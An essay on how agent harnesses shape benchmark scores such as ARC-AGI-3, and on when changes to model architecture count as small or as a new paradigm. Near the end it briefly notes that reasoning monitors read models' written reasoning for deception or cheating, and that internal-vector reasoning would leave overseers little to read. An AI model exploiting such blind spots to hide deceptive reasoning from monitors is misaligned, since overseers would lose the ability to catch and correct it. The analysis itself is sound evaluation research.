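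The harnesses differ in what the model can still see when it chooses its next move. The Standard harness keeps a plain-text record of the game and the model's visible replies, and the model is told that it can keep notes in those replies. This harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest turns once the record passes 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning available from one request to the next and compacts old turns instead of dropping them.

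ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies, because every company's model plays through the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Adapter score instead measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes both scores.

Scores from different harnesses aren't directly comparable. After the launch, a widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, as the news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

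Both scores describe a model with a harness, since a bare model can't play a game at all. The 62.7% is for Astra with a harness that any model could use, and the 99.9% is for Astra with something close to the memory it has in OpenAI's products. The 99.9% is therefore the better figure for claims about the agents that companies sell, and the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with another company's model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called Astra the best model his organisation had ever tested and said that it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That 96% comes from the Adapter runs, so it is a result for the wider system.

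OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with summaries of anything too long to keep. Without those, Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. Turning both on raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its objection is reasonable. The people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect the Standard harness puts the model at a disadvantage.

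The TNW headline, on the other hand, goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. With much the same two features, Sol scored only 38.3% and a later model scored 99%, so the harness isn't what solves the games.

### Which part of the harness mattered

In one row of Astra's results, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none", even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting. This suggests that the handling of old turns matters more than private reasoning.

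Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the components for a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the public games. He started from the Standard harness and changed it in steps. The mean scores were:

- 9.2 with the Standard harness
- 63.1 when a summary by the model replaced old turns, which the Standard harness would have dropped
- 36.3 when he then took out the sentence that invites the model to keep notes
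- 71.8 with the Provider Adapter, which adds the model's own private reasoning

On these figures, summaries and notes together recover 86% of the gap without any private reasoning. Lencevicius warns that the numbers are fragile. He counted one run for each harness and game, and he chose games where the published gap was large. Two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. Private reasoning accounts for either 57% or 35% of the gap, depending on which version of another run he counts. The safest conclusion is that dropping old turns lowered scores substantially in these games. It is uncertain how much each of the other factors contributed.

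### Two older cases

This kind of dispute goes back at least to June 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported scoring 50% on the public test set of the first ARC benchmark. Each of its static puzzles gives a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, then used ordinary software to run them on the examples and select those that produced the right grids. He also wrote long prompts with worked examples and gave GPT-4o descriptions of the grids that were easier to read than the raw data.

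Critics said this was no "LLM solution", and they had a point if the system was GPT-4o alone, which solved far fewer of the puzzles when it answered directly. But GPT-4o wrote every program, and the software around it only ran and checked them. Sampling 8,000 programs at random would solve essentially none of the puzzles. The result should therefore be credited to the widest of the four systems, which includes Greenblatt himself. It was good evidence that GPT-4o could occasionally propose the right rule, but weak evidence that an agent could have reached 50% without someone like Greenblatt to set it up.

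A year later xAI published three scores for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The model scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search and a code interpreter, and 44.4% when several agents with those tools worked on each question in parallel. A model can answer exam questions on its own, though it can't play a game that way, so here the 25.4% describes the trained model. Adding tools gives the model new material, including what other people have written on the web. The additional agents add only computing, since they are copies of the same model with the same tools.

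xAI labelled all three scores, and nobody needed to dispute which was correct. The trouble starts when someone quotes 44.4% in support of a claim about what the network learned, or 25.4% as the limit of what the product can do.

### Thirty-two versions of one agent

Cases like these compare only two or three harnesses. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, held the model fixed and tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt. The planning block, for instance, contained an instruction to think before each action about what information was still needed and how best to find it.

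The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the agent averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent got 43% correct with the best combination (tool use, structured reasoning and reflection) and 24% with all five components.

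To give each component its share of the credit, Liu computed Shapley values, a measure from game theory. For component i it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! (4 − |C|)! / 5! ] · [ F(C ∪ {i}) − F(C) ],

where the sum covers every set C of the other four components, |C| is the number of components in C, and F is the score. In words, it is the average change in score from adding the component, over every order in which someone could assemble the agent. On HotpotQA tool use got +0.177, while planning got −0.029 and memory −0.016. Part of the credit for tool use is an artefact, because that block also contained the command for submitting an answer.

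Extra components lowered scores less with better models. With the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, the best combination scored 0.441 and the full set 0.372, but the difference was not statistically significant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, every combination Liu tested, including the full set, scored about 0.40. Haiku did no better or worse when given a paragraph telling it to plan.

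The experiment was narrow. Its agents had at most four steps, so planning and memory had little chance to help, and a paragraph about memory is very different from a database or compaction. Still, the results show that a component's value can depend on the model and the task, and that the same component can help in one case and hurt in another. A list of an agent's parts is therefore not enough to tell which ones its performance depends on.

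### One harness for three kinds of task

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, asked how much of a harness must be specific to the task. His general agent consists of Codex, a workspace with files and Python, and a short script that prompts Codex to continue whenever it stops early. He used it unchanged on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, on 106 text-based mazes, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks. Each environment had its own description of the task and possible actions.

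He then changed one instruction. The original told Codex to continue until it had completed the task. The new version told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. Nobody answered these reports, and the script just reminded Codex of the goal and told it to continue.

For ARC-AGI-3 he also tested two agents with harnesses made for those games. One was the stop-and-report agent with a script that restarts a level after a lost game, which Codex otherwise had to do for itself. The other came from his earlier work. It files observations by level and attempt and requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works. These are the mean scores, mostly over three complete runs:

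| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Made for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Stop-and-report also raised the score in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, which were not used to design it. On Terminal-Bench, it raised some scores and lowered others, by small amounts.

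The specialised harnesses contained no hidden information about the games. The general agent did worse even though the task description told it when to restart a level and it could organise its observations in any way. Rodionov concludes that having useful information is different from using it well. But the better agents also used more inference. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the agent made for ARC-AGI-3 used nearly seven times as much as the general agent, by his measure of cost, so he could not separate the effect of better organisation from that of more inference.

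The specialised agent's lead over the general one falls from 25.6 points in the top row to 8.3 in the bottom row. Stronger models may need less help, but the lead may also shrink because scores cannot exceed 100%. In the bottom row, the specialised agent still leaves about four fifths less unsolved than the general agent does.

Compared with OpenAI's figures, these results show how widely one model's scores can vary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% with the Standard harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. It scored 89.6% in Rodionov's general agent and 97.9% in his specialised one. Rodionov's agents could also write and run code and received pictures of the board as well as text, and he set his own limit on actions per level. Still, the model's weights were the same in every run, so Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the agent system and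 test conditions as well as the model.

### How planning and memory moved into the weights

In 2023, planning was fairly clearly part of the software rather than the model. Auto-GPT's software stored the list of subtasks and fed them to GPT-4 one at a time. Other agents of that period were pipelines, in which a developer fixed the order of the calls to the model (one to plan, one to act, one to criticise). The model wrote the text at each stage, while the software held the plan and the memory.

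Developers have since trained much of this into the model, and the loop around it has become simpler. A reasoning model such as o1 doesn't need a separate program to make it plan. In Codex, the harness still offers a planning tool, but the model decides when to call it.

Memory has moved only partly into the model. Something outside the network still has to store the text, but the model now does most of the work of choosing what to keep and compressing it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra made up its own shorthand for notes, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` for a sequence of moves. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

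An agent's memory system may not help, and can even hurt, until the model has been trained to use it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested an open model, Qwen, on 100 tasks derived from the first ARC benchmark. Before training, Qwen solved 31 tasks in a plain loop with no memory, but only 18 in a harness with programs and notes. After training on an expert's guidance, it solved 47 to 52. Part of what it learned was how to operate the harness.

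Some developers now treat the harness as part of the training material. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen models to work in unfamiliar harnesses. The researchers made three versions of each of five harness components, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained the models on office-like tasks with two different harnesses per task, then tested them on harnesses held out of training.

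The phrase "the model alone" covers more in 2026 than it did in 2023. A sceptic who said in 2023 that LLMs could not plan without outside software was talking about networks with no training in planning at length. The same claim today refers to networks with that training, so the old evidence doesn't apply to it. The boundary between model and harness is also harder to place. The Codex harness passes the encrypted item produced by compaction from one call to the next, but only OpenAI's service can use it, so whether the item is part of the model or the harness is close to a matter of taste.

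Training of this kind also makes it harder to learn anything by removing a harness. OpenAI trained Sol to rely on its earlier reasoning, so its 13.3% without that reasoning may partly reflect an unfamiliar situation and is not a pure measure of what the network can do.

### Three tests for a part

When people disagree about whether some part belongs to the system, it helps to ask three things about it.

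*Does performance survive the part's removal?* If it does, the score also holds for the narrower system, and it hardly matters whether the part counts as belonging to the system. Astra keeps about two thirds of its score at maximum effort without retained reasoning and compaction, so the full score needs them. But the answer can depend heavily on the task. In a second experiment, Lencevicius gave GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, short episodes in which it saw a fact early and needed it later. With the full history, it was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness had dropped the early turns, it was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it could not. Testing only on tasks where the fact can be looked up would suggest that memory is dispensable. A fair test would also train the model for a while without the part before measuring its performance,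 which is expensive, and none of the experiments described here did so.

Parts that work the same way across tasks belong to a general agent. Compaction and Rodionov's stop-and-report instruction both work the same way in a game and in a README job, but filing observations by level and attempt makes sense only for games with levels. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends building harnesses in two layers, a general base and adapters for each field, which would at least show which parts are general. A product with many adapters can be very useful, but if each new field needs another one, the agent's range is limited by how many adapters people have built.

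*Who supplied the task knowledge in it?* Greenblatt wrote the grid descriptions and worked examples for GPT-4o, so he was part of the system that scored 50%. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, Astra built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then a combat program, then a program to predict the patrols. These tools fail the test of being the same across tasks, but they count as the agent's own work because no person supplied what was in them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes agents that go further by revising their own harness as they play, including its memory, skills and tools, with clear gains on ARC-AGI-3.

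| Part | Does performance survive removal? | Same across tasks? | Source of the task knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's retained reasoning and compaction | Partly (98.6% falls to 62.7%) | Yes | The model |
| Grok 4's search and code tools | Partly (38.6% falls to 25.4%) | Yes | The model and the authors of web pages |
| Scripted restarts, with Sol at max | Mostly (93.3% falls to 91.0%) | No | Rodionov, using a rule the agent already had |
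| Astra's own tools in PRO-LONG | Yes (99.9% in a harness without them) | No | The model |

An agent system's own knowledge cannot be cleanly separated from the knowledge people gave it. People designed the training that produced the weights and wrote most of the text used in it, and a company can always add examples of a popular benchmark to the next training run. For AGI, the important case is the next unfamiliar job. If a person has to write a prompt, a script or a set of training tasks before the system can do that job, that person counts as part of the system.

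## When a change to the architecture is small and when it makes a new kind of system

Developers sometimes redesign the network inside an agent between releases. If an agent reaches AGI in 2030 with a network that stores information about past inputs quite differently from today's transformers, people will disagree about whether it counts as a "current" agent.

A modification is small if it leaves a system the same kind of system by a criterion stated beforehand. People use at least four criteria, often without stating them: whether the new system matches a list of parts, how recently the old and new designs had a common ancestor, how large the improvement is, and whether what researchers know about the old system still holds for the new one. Developers have already made several changes that are small by some of these criteria but not by others.

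### How the changes work

Many of the proposed changes concern attention. For the token at position t, an ordinary attention layer computes

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d),

where both sums run over all tokens up to t. The query q is a list of d numbers that represents what would be relevant at the current position. Every token has a key k, which the layer compares with the query, and a value v, which is the information it contributes. Closer matches get more weight. The model has to keep all the keys and values, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, and the total work grows with the square of the length.

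Sparse attention keeps this formula but sums over only some of the tokens. In DeepSeek's version, a lightweight indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the full calculation runs only on the best matches. The indexer's compute still grows with the square of the input length, according to an article on SoylentNews. The same article reports that a start-up called Subquadratic claims to have avoided this growth, but the company isn't releasing its weights.

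Linear attention replaces exp(q·k) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, show that the layer then no longer needs the individual keys and values. It can add them up as it goes:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜ φ(qₜ).

S is a fixed-size grid of numbers, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But the model has to compress all the earlier tokens into S, and new information can overwrite old.

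State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, also update a fixed-size state at each token, but the idea came from control theory. A hybrid combines a few ordinary attention layers with many linear-attention or state-space layers. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 linear-attention layers and 16 ordinary ones, according to *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026). Its ordinary layers store 65,536 bytes per token, or about 66 GB for a million tokens. If all 64 layers were ordinary layers of the same shape, they would store about 262 GB. Hybrids are now common among open models, and Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists examples from Alibaba, NVIDIA and IBM.

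The two kinds of layer have different strengths. The research institute Ai2 compared its model Olmo Hybrid with a transformer and found that the hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, as well as words that depend on following what is happening in the text, such as pronouns. The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the next word repeated something from earlier in the text, since attention can look that up directly.

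Each transformer layer has an attention block and a second block that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts network keeps the attention block and replaces the second with many smaller blocks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so the network can have many more weights without more computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

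Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks or noise and fill in or correct many positions at once, over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. The network that does this is usually a transformer.

Some experimental models reason by running extra rounds of computation on their internal vectors, and produce text only at the end. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes one called BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway. It has 150 million weights and solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC benchmark. Pathway says that GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, did slightly better at about 11 times the cost. Many larger models score far higher, so BDH-CQ is at best evidence that this approach is cheaper.

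### Checking the parts against a list

The best-known wager on this subject is between two researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* Traders on Manifold, where people bet on such questions mostly with play money, put the chance at 64%. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% for a very similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

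Rush explained his side of the wager to Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*. An early state-space model called S4 had impressed him, and he wanted to bet that a small laboratory could find something new, but he expected to lose. Very large training runs take years of planning, which makes companies conservative, and manufacturers build hardware for designs that already work. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. If transformers still lead on 1 January, it could be because nobody spent enough on an alternative.

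The wager's outcome also depends on how the word "like" is interpreted. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush was unsure whether one made of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle. A trader on Manifold reports that Rush considers a mixture of experts a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids, and the only reply came from someone who was betting on "yes". Because the newest commercial designs are secret, settling the wager may require some guesswork.

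Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who writes about AI, tried to remove this kind of doubt in his Manifold question *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which asks whether that model will have a "transformer-like architecture". Under his definition, such an architecture must have self-attention or a close approximation, blocks that process each position separately, and some way to encode position. Developers may make attention sparse or replace its formula with a kernel (the function φ of linear attention). They may also generate many tokens in parallel, and may add recurrent layers, state layers or an external memory as long as self-attention remains. The market put the probability of a transformer-like architecture at 63%.

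Barnett's list is so broad that a successful language model would be unlikely to fail it unless it was designed to. Hybrids and most diffusion models pass. A network with an added memory that let it keep learning during use would also pass, although many sceptics think this ability is exactly what current systems lack.

Another market, Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, uses a different test. It requires a model "meaningfully different from an auto-regressive transformer" by the end of 2026. (Auto-regressive models generate each token from the ones before it.) A mixture of experts doesn't qualify, but a diffusion model or a significant fusion of a transformer with other components does. The new model must also be clearly better than earlier LLMs in some important way and about as good at most other tasks. So if a diffusion model took the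 lead, it could count as a new architecture in this market but as more of the same in Barnett's.

An earlier version of the question, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, used the phrase "different from a transformer" and already counted diffusion models, which makes little sense if the diffusion model is itself a transformer. Adding "auto-regressive" fixed that, but traders still disagreed about Mamba-3, a state-space model from 2026. An account marked as a bot argued that Mamba-3 met every condition and bought more "yes" shares, and another trader told it to check the conditions again. The market stood at 28%.

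Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has the most exact rule. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers contain more than half of the weights in the layers that mix information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence and state-space layers such as Mamba do not.

This rule gives no clear answer for Qwen3.6-27B, because many of its 64 layers use linear attention, which updates a state at each token and so can also be counted as recurrence. If linear attention counts as attention, every layer uses attention and the model is a transformer; otherwise only a quarter do, and it is not. Raje and colleagues blur the distinction further by calling Mamba itself a variant of linear attention. In unclear cases the market relies on how the developers promote the model, so a company's publicity can decide the answer. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the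 top AI model before 2027?* deliberately uses a similar test, counting a model as a diffusion model if its maker's documents clearly describe it as one.

Some markets don't use a list. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted a design as new only if it was at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks. That is closer to what people mean by a paradigm shift, but no one has a way to measure such differences. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* has an explicit rule that excludes hybrids.

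Anyone can write down a list of parts before the result is known, but the list gives no reason to care about those parts. Swapping one kind of layer for another might change nothing a user could notice, yet it would still count as a new architecture under the list.

### How far back the designs have a common ancestor

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests thinking of AI designs as an evolutionary tree. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers and LLMs in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. When someone says that AGI needs a new paradigm, he asks which of these landmarks AGI will share with LLMs.

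Alexander thinks AGI will very likely be a neural network and will probably use deep learning. By his account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, though not from LLMs, so its common ancestor with LLMs would date from about 2010. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun and Marcus both want a new paradigm, but Marcus's proposal departs further from present systems. Alexander uses the tree mainly to estimate how soon a new paradigm might arrive.

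Ancestry works best as a test of whether a change is small when each design descends from a single earlier one, but AI designs often combine several. A hybrid model takes its attention layers from the 2017 transformer and its other layers from recurrent networks, which are decades older. Its common ancestor with current LLMs is therefore recent or remote depending on which line of descent one follows. Diffusion language models raise a similar problem because they combine a transformer with a method of generation that first succeeded with images.

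Choosing the tree's landmarks also requires deciding beforehand which changes were large, so the tree can't be used to test whether a change is large. Alexander's last two landmarks are changes in training that didn't alter the network, and he omits mixture-of-experts, which changed the network. These choices seem right if the list is about what made AI more useful. Systems with a recent common ancestor can also behave differently. A text predictor and the reasoning model built from it are about as closely related as two systems can be, but only the reasoning model can reliably do competition mathematics.

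### How much computing the change is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring the size of a change's effect by its compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the change.

Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 50% on a test, that the same design trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 60%, and that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute in between. A new prompting method raises the first model's score to 56%, which is six tenths of the improvement from training with ten times the compute. Reaching 56% through more training would have taken 10^0.6 times the compute, so the method's compute-equivalent gain is about 4.

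Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to improvements made after the main training, including tools, better prompts, harnesses and extra training on selected data. Most of those they surveyed improved results on the relevant benchmark by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. By this measure, changes to the software around a model can be larger than changes to its network.

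Olmo Hybrid, which changes the network, reached the same accuracy as a transformer with half the training data, according to Auptim's *The Post-Transformer Era Begins*. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. With 7 billion weights and, say, 6 trillion tokens, the transformer would need 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The hybrid would need half the tokens and so about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, a twofold gain. That is less than Davidson and colleagues found for most of the improvements in their survey, although Auptim's article, a promotional piece, presents it as the end of an era. The hybrid also needs less memory in use, which this figure doesn't include.

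A compute-equivalent gain can also depend on scale. Suppose that the old design's loss falls with training compute C as A·C⁻ᵃ and the new design's as B·C⁻ᵇ. The old design then matches the new one when it has

(A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

times as much compute. If the exponents a and b are equal, this is a constant. If b is larger, the gain grows with C. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.06 (made-up values), it grows as C^0.2, so a change worth a factor of 3 in a small experiment would be worth a factor of 30 at 100,000 times the scale.

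Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers displaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, while most other innovations had much the same effect at every size. Including this growth, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

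So a small trial can badly underestimate a new design. That is a reason to be cautious in judging any of the network changes above that nobody has tested at the largest scale. They may have no hidden advantages, though, and their gains could also shrink with scale.

A more basic problem with judging a change by the size of its effect is that a modest addition can have an enormous effect on a particular task without making a new kind of system. A change with a gain of 5 does what five times more training would do, and people who think scale is enough already expect far larger increases than that. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the missing change must therefore either be worth more than any affordable increase in compute or do something that no amount of compute can. But some modest additions also do things that no amount of compute can. More training on old text can't give a model the contents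 of a file someone saved this morning, but a tool for opening files can, and few people would call that tool a new paradigm.

### Whether old findings still hold

The last criterion is how much of what people know about current LLMs still applies after the change. Researchers know a good deal about how loss falls in transformer LLMs as training grows, which skills appear, how the models fail, and which safety methods work on them. If this knowledge carries over, it makes sense to treat the new system as the same kind as the old one.

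Conversion experiments directly test part of this question. Researchers take a finished transformer, replace attention layers and train it a little more. Raje and colleagues converted two 36-layer transformers, keeping ordinary attention in only nine layers of each. Earlier conversion methods had produced models that did well on short multiple-choice tests but badly on long tasks. The best of six earlier methods kept 68% of the original model's ability to retrieve facts from long texts and averaged 21.6% on mathematics.

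Raje and colleagues traced much of this collapse to accumulating errors. When a converted model makes a mistake in its output, the mistake enters the fixed-size state and affects every later prediction. Earlier methods trained the models on text from a fixed collection, so the models were not trained to recover from their own mistakes. The new method adds a stage in which the converted model generates text and the original model scores each token. With about 3 billion training tokens in total, the converted models matched the originals on retrieval and reached 83% and 93% of their scores in mathematics. Most of the skill had survived the change of layers, but the models needed the right training to recover it.

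It is easy to overestimate how much of a model's ability carries over when its architecture changes. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Microsoft, compared models converted to linear attention with a much cruder alternative. The alternative was the original transformer, without further training, with its attention restricted to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it kept 93.2% of the original's score on average, compared with 92.4% for the best conversion method.

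A model that can see only 64 tokens has lost something important, but its MMLU score barely drops. The loss is clear on GSM8K, whose school mathematics problems require written working. One Qwen model's GSM8K score fell from 75.6% to zero with a 64-token window, and reached only 41.7% with a 512-token window. Most of the converted models also did badly on GSM8K. Claims that skills carry over should therefore be based on long tasks in which the model has to use its own earlier output, as agents do.

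Two architectures can perform equally well at one size and differently at another, so their scaling trends need to be tested separately. Whether safety findings carry over to a new architecture has been studied least. Developers now monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of deception or cheating. They could still do this with a mixture-of-experts network, and probably with a hybrid. A model that reasons in internal vectors instead of text would leave them little or nothing to read, even if it were built from ordinary transformer layers.

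Carry-over is the hardest criterion to state beforehand, but one could require the new system to keep 95% of the old one's score on a fixed set of tests, including long ones. The models from Raje and colleagues would pass on retrieval and fail on mathematics. The threshold is arbitrary, and even ordinary further training can make a model lose skills. People also have to build the new system before they can apply the test.

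### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the four criteria to the changes described above and to reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and R1. The parts column uses Barnett's list unless otherwise noted. Where nobody has measured size or carry-over well, the entries are rough judgements.

| Change | Parts list | Shared ancestry | Size of effect | Carry-over | Disagreement? |
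|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Same kind | Recent (2017) | Moderate | Mostly | No |
| Sparse attention | Same kind | Recent (2017) | Mainly lower cost on long inputs | Mostly | No |
| Linear attention throughout | Same kind if it approximates attention closely | Recent or remote, by choice of parent | Lower cost, often worse results after conversion | Poor on long tasks in most conversions | **Yes** |
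| State-space or linear hybrid | Same kind; unclear under the majority rule | Two parents | About 2 for Olmo Hybrid, on weak evidence | Good after suitable training | **Yes** |
| Diffusion language model | Same kind; new in the "significant advancement" market | Two parents | Mainly speed so far | Uncertain, since generation works differently | **Yes** |
| Reasoning on internal states | Same kind if the layers use attention | Recent or remote, by design | Unproven at scale | Monitoring of written reasoning fails | **Yes** |
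| Reasoning training | No change to the network | Recent (2022) | Large in mathematics and code | Skills do, older forecasts do not | **Yes** |

Judging a change by the system's parts and judging it by its effect on forecasts conflict most sharply over reasoning training. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised its V3 base model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The network stayed the same, so judged by its parts, this was a small modification, or no modification of the architecture at all. But it was a large change for forecasting, because a forecast based only on the amount of text prediction would have missed the improvement.

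The right criterion therefore depends on the purpose. For a wager, both sides must accept the result, so a parts list works best, provided it includes a rule for classifying hybrids. For judging whether past trends or safety tests still apply, the right criterion is carry-over, and ancestry is only a rough substitute for it. In the claim that current agents could scale to AGI, "small" should at least mean that existing training methods and most existing findings still apply after the change. Otherwise the evidence about current agents, on which the claim rests, would not be evidence about the system that is supposed to reach AGI.

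### Brumby-14B, a transformer with its attention removed

Brumby-14B is a difficult case for all four criteria. Manifest AI, a small company, released it in October 2025. The company started with Qwen3-14B, a transformer that Alibaba had already trained, replaced all its attention layers with a layer called power retention, and continued training. According to Manifest AI's *Brumby-14b-base*, the further training took 60 hours on 32 H100 chips and cost $4,000.

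Power retention is closely related to linear attention. Its state changes at each token by

Sₜ = gₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ,

where g is a number that lets old content fade. The function φ lists products of the entries in its input. With the setting that Brumby uses, it lists the products of all pairs, so φ(q)·φ(k) equals (q·k)². In effect the layer weighs earlier tokens by the square of the match instead of its exponential.

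The price is plausible for the conversion alone, since 1,920 chip-hours at about $2 each come to roughly $4,000. Manifest AI compares it with a typical $200,000 for training a model of this size from scratch, but the training Brumby inherited from Qwen3 would cost far more than that. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For 14 billion weights, that is around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost several million dollars at the same hourly rate. Brumby is evidence that converting a transformer is cheap, but not that anyone can train a comparable model without a transformer to start from.

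Manifest AI's claims about quality are mixed on its own figures. It says that after 3,000 steps Brumby matched Qwen's loss on the new training data and that the benchmarks followed the same trend. These are the scores it published:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-14B | Brumby-14B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 0.94 | 0.89 | 95% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 0.81 | 0.77 | 95% |
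| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.78 | 0.71 | 91% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 0.75 | 0.57 | 76% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.84 | 0.88 | 105% |
| GSM8K Platinum | A corrected GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.87 | 99% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.54 | 0.62 | 115% |

The ARC in this table is an older set of questions, unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles. Brumby is behind on six of the eight tests, and far behind on MMLU-Pro and programming. It is ahead on two mathematics tests, but the new layers may not be the reason, because Brumby also trained on new data. Testing this would require giving the original Qwen model the same extra training with its attention left in place, and Manifest AI's results don't include that comparison.

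The GSM8K score is the most impressive of these figures. Keeping 91% of an MMLU score means little when a 64-token window does about as well on other models. But the best GSM8K score among the converted models that Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested was 44.1%, down from 75.1% before conversion. If Brumby's 88% is right, its conversion was much more successful. The comparison is loose because the base models and training differ. Power retention was also not among the twelve methods in their main table.

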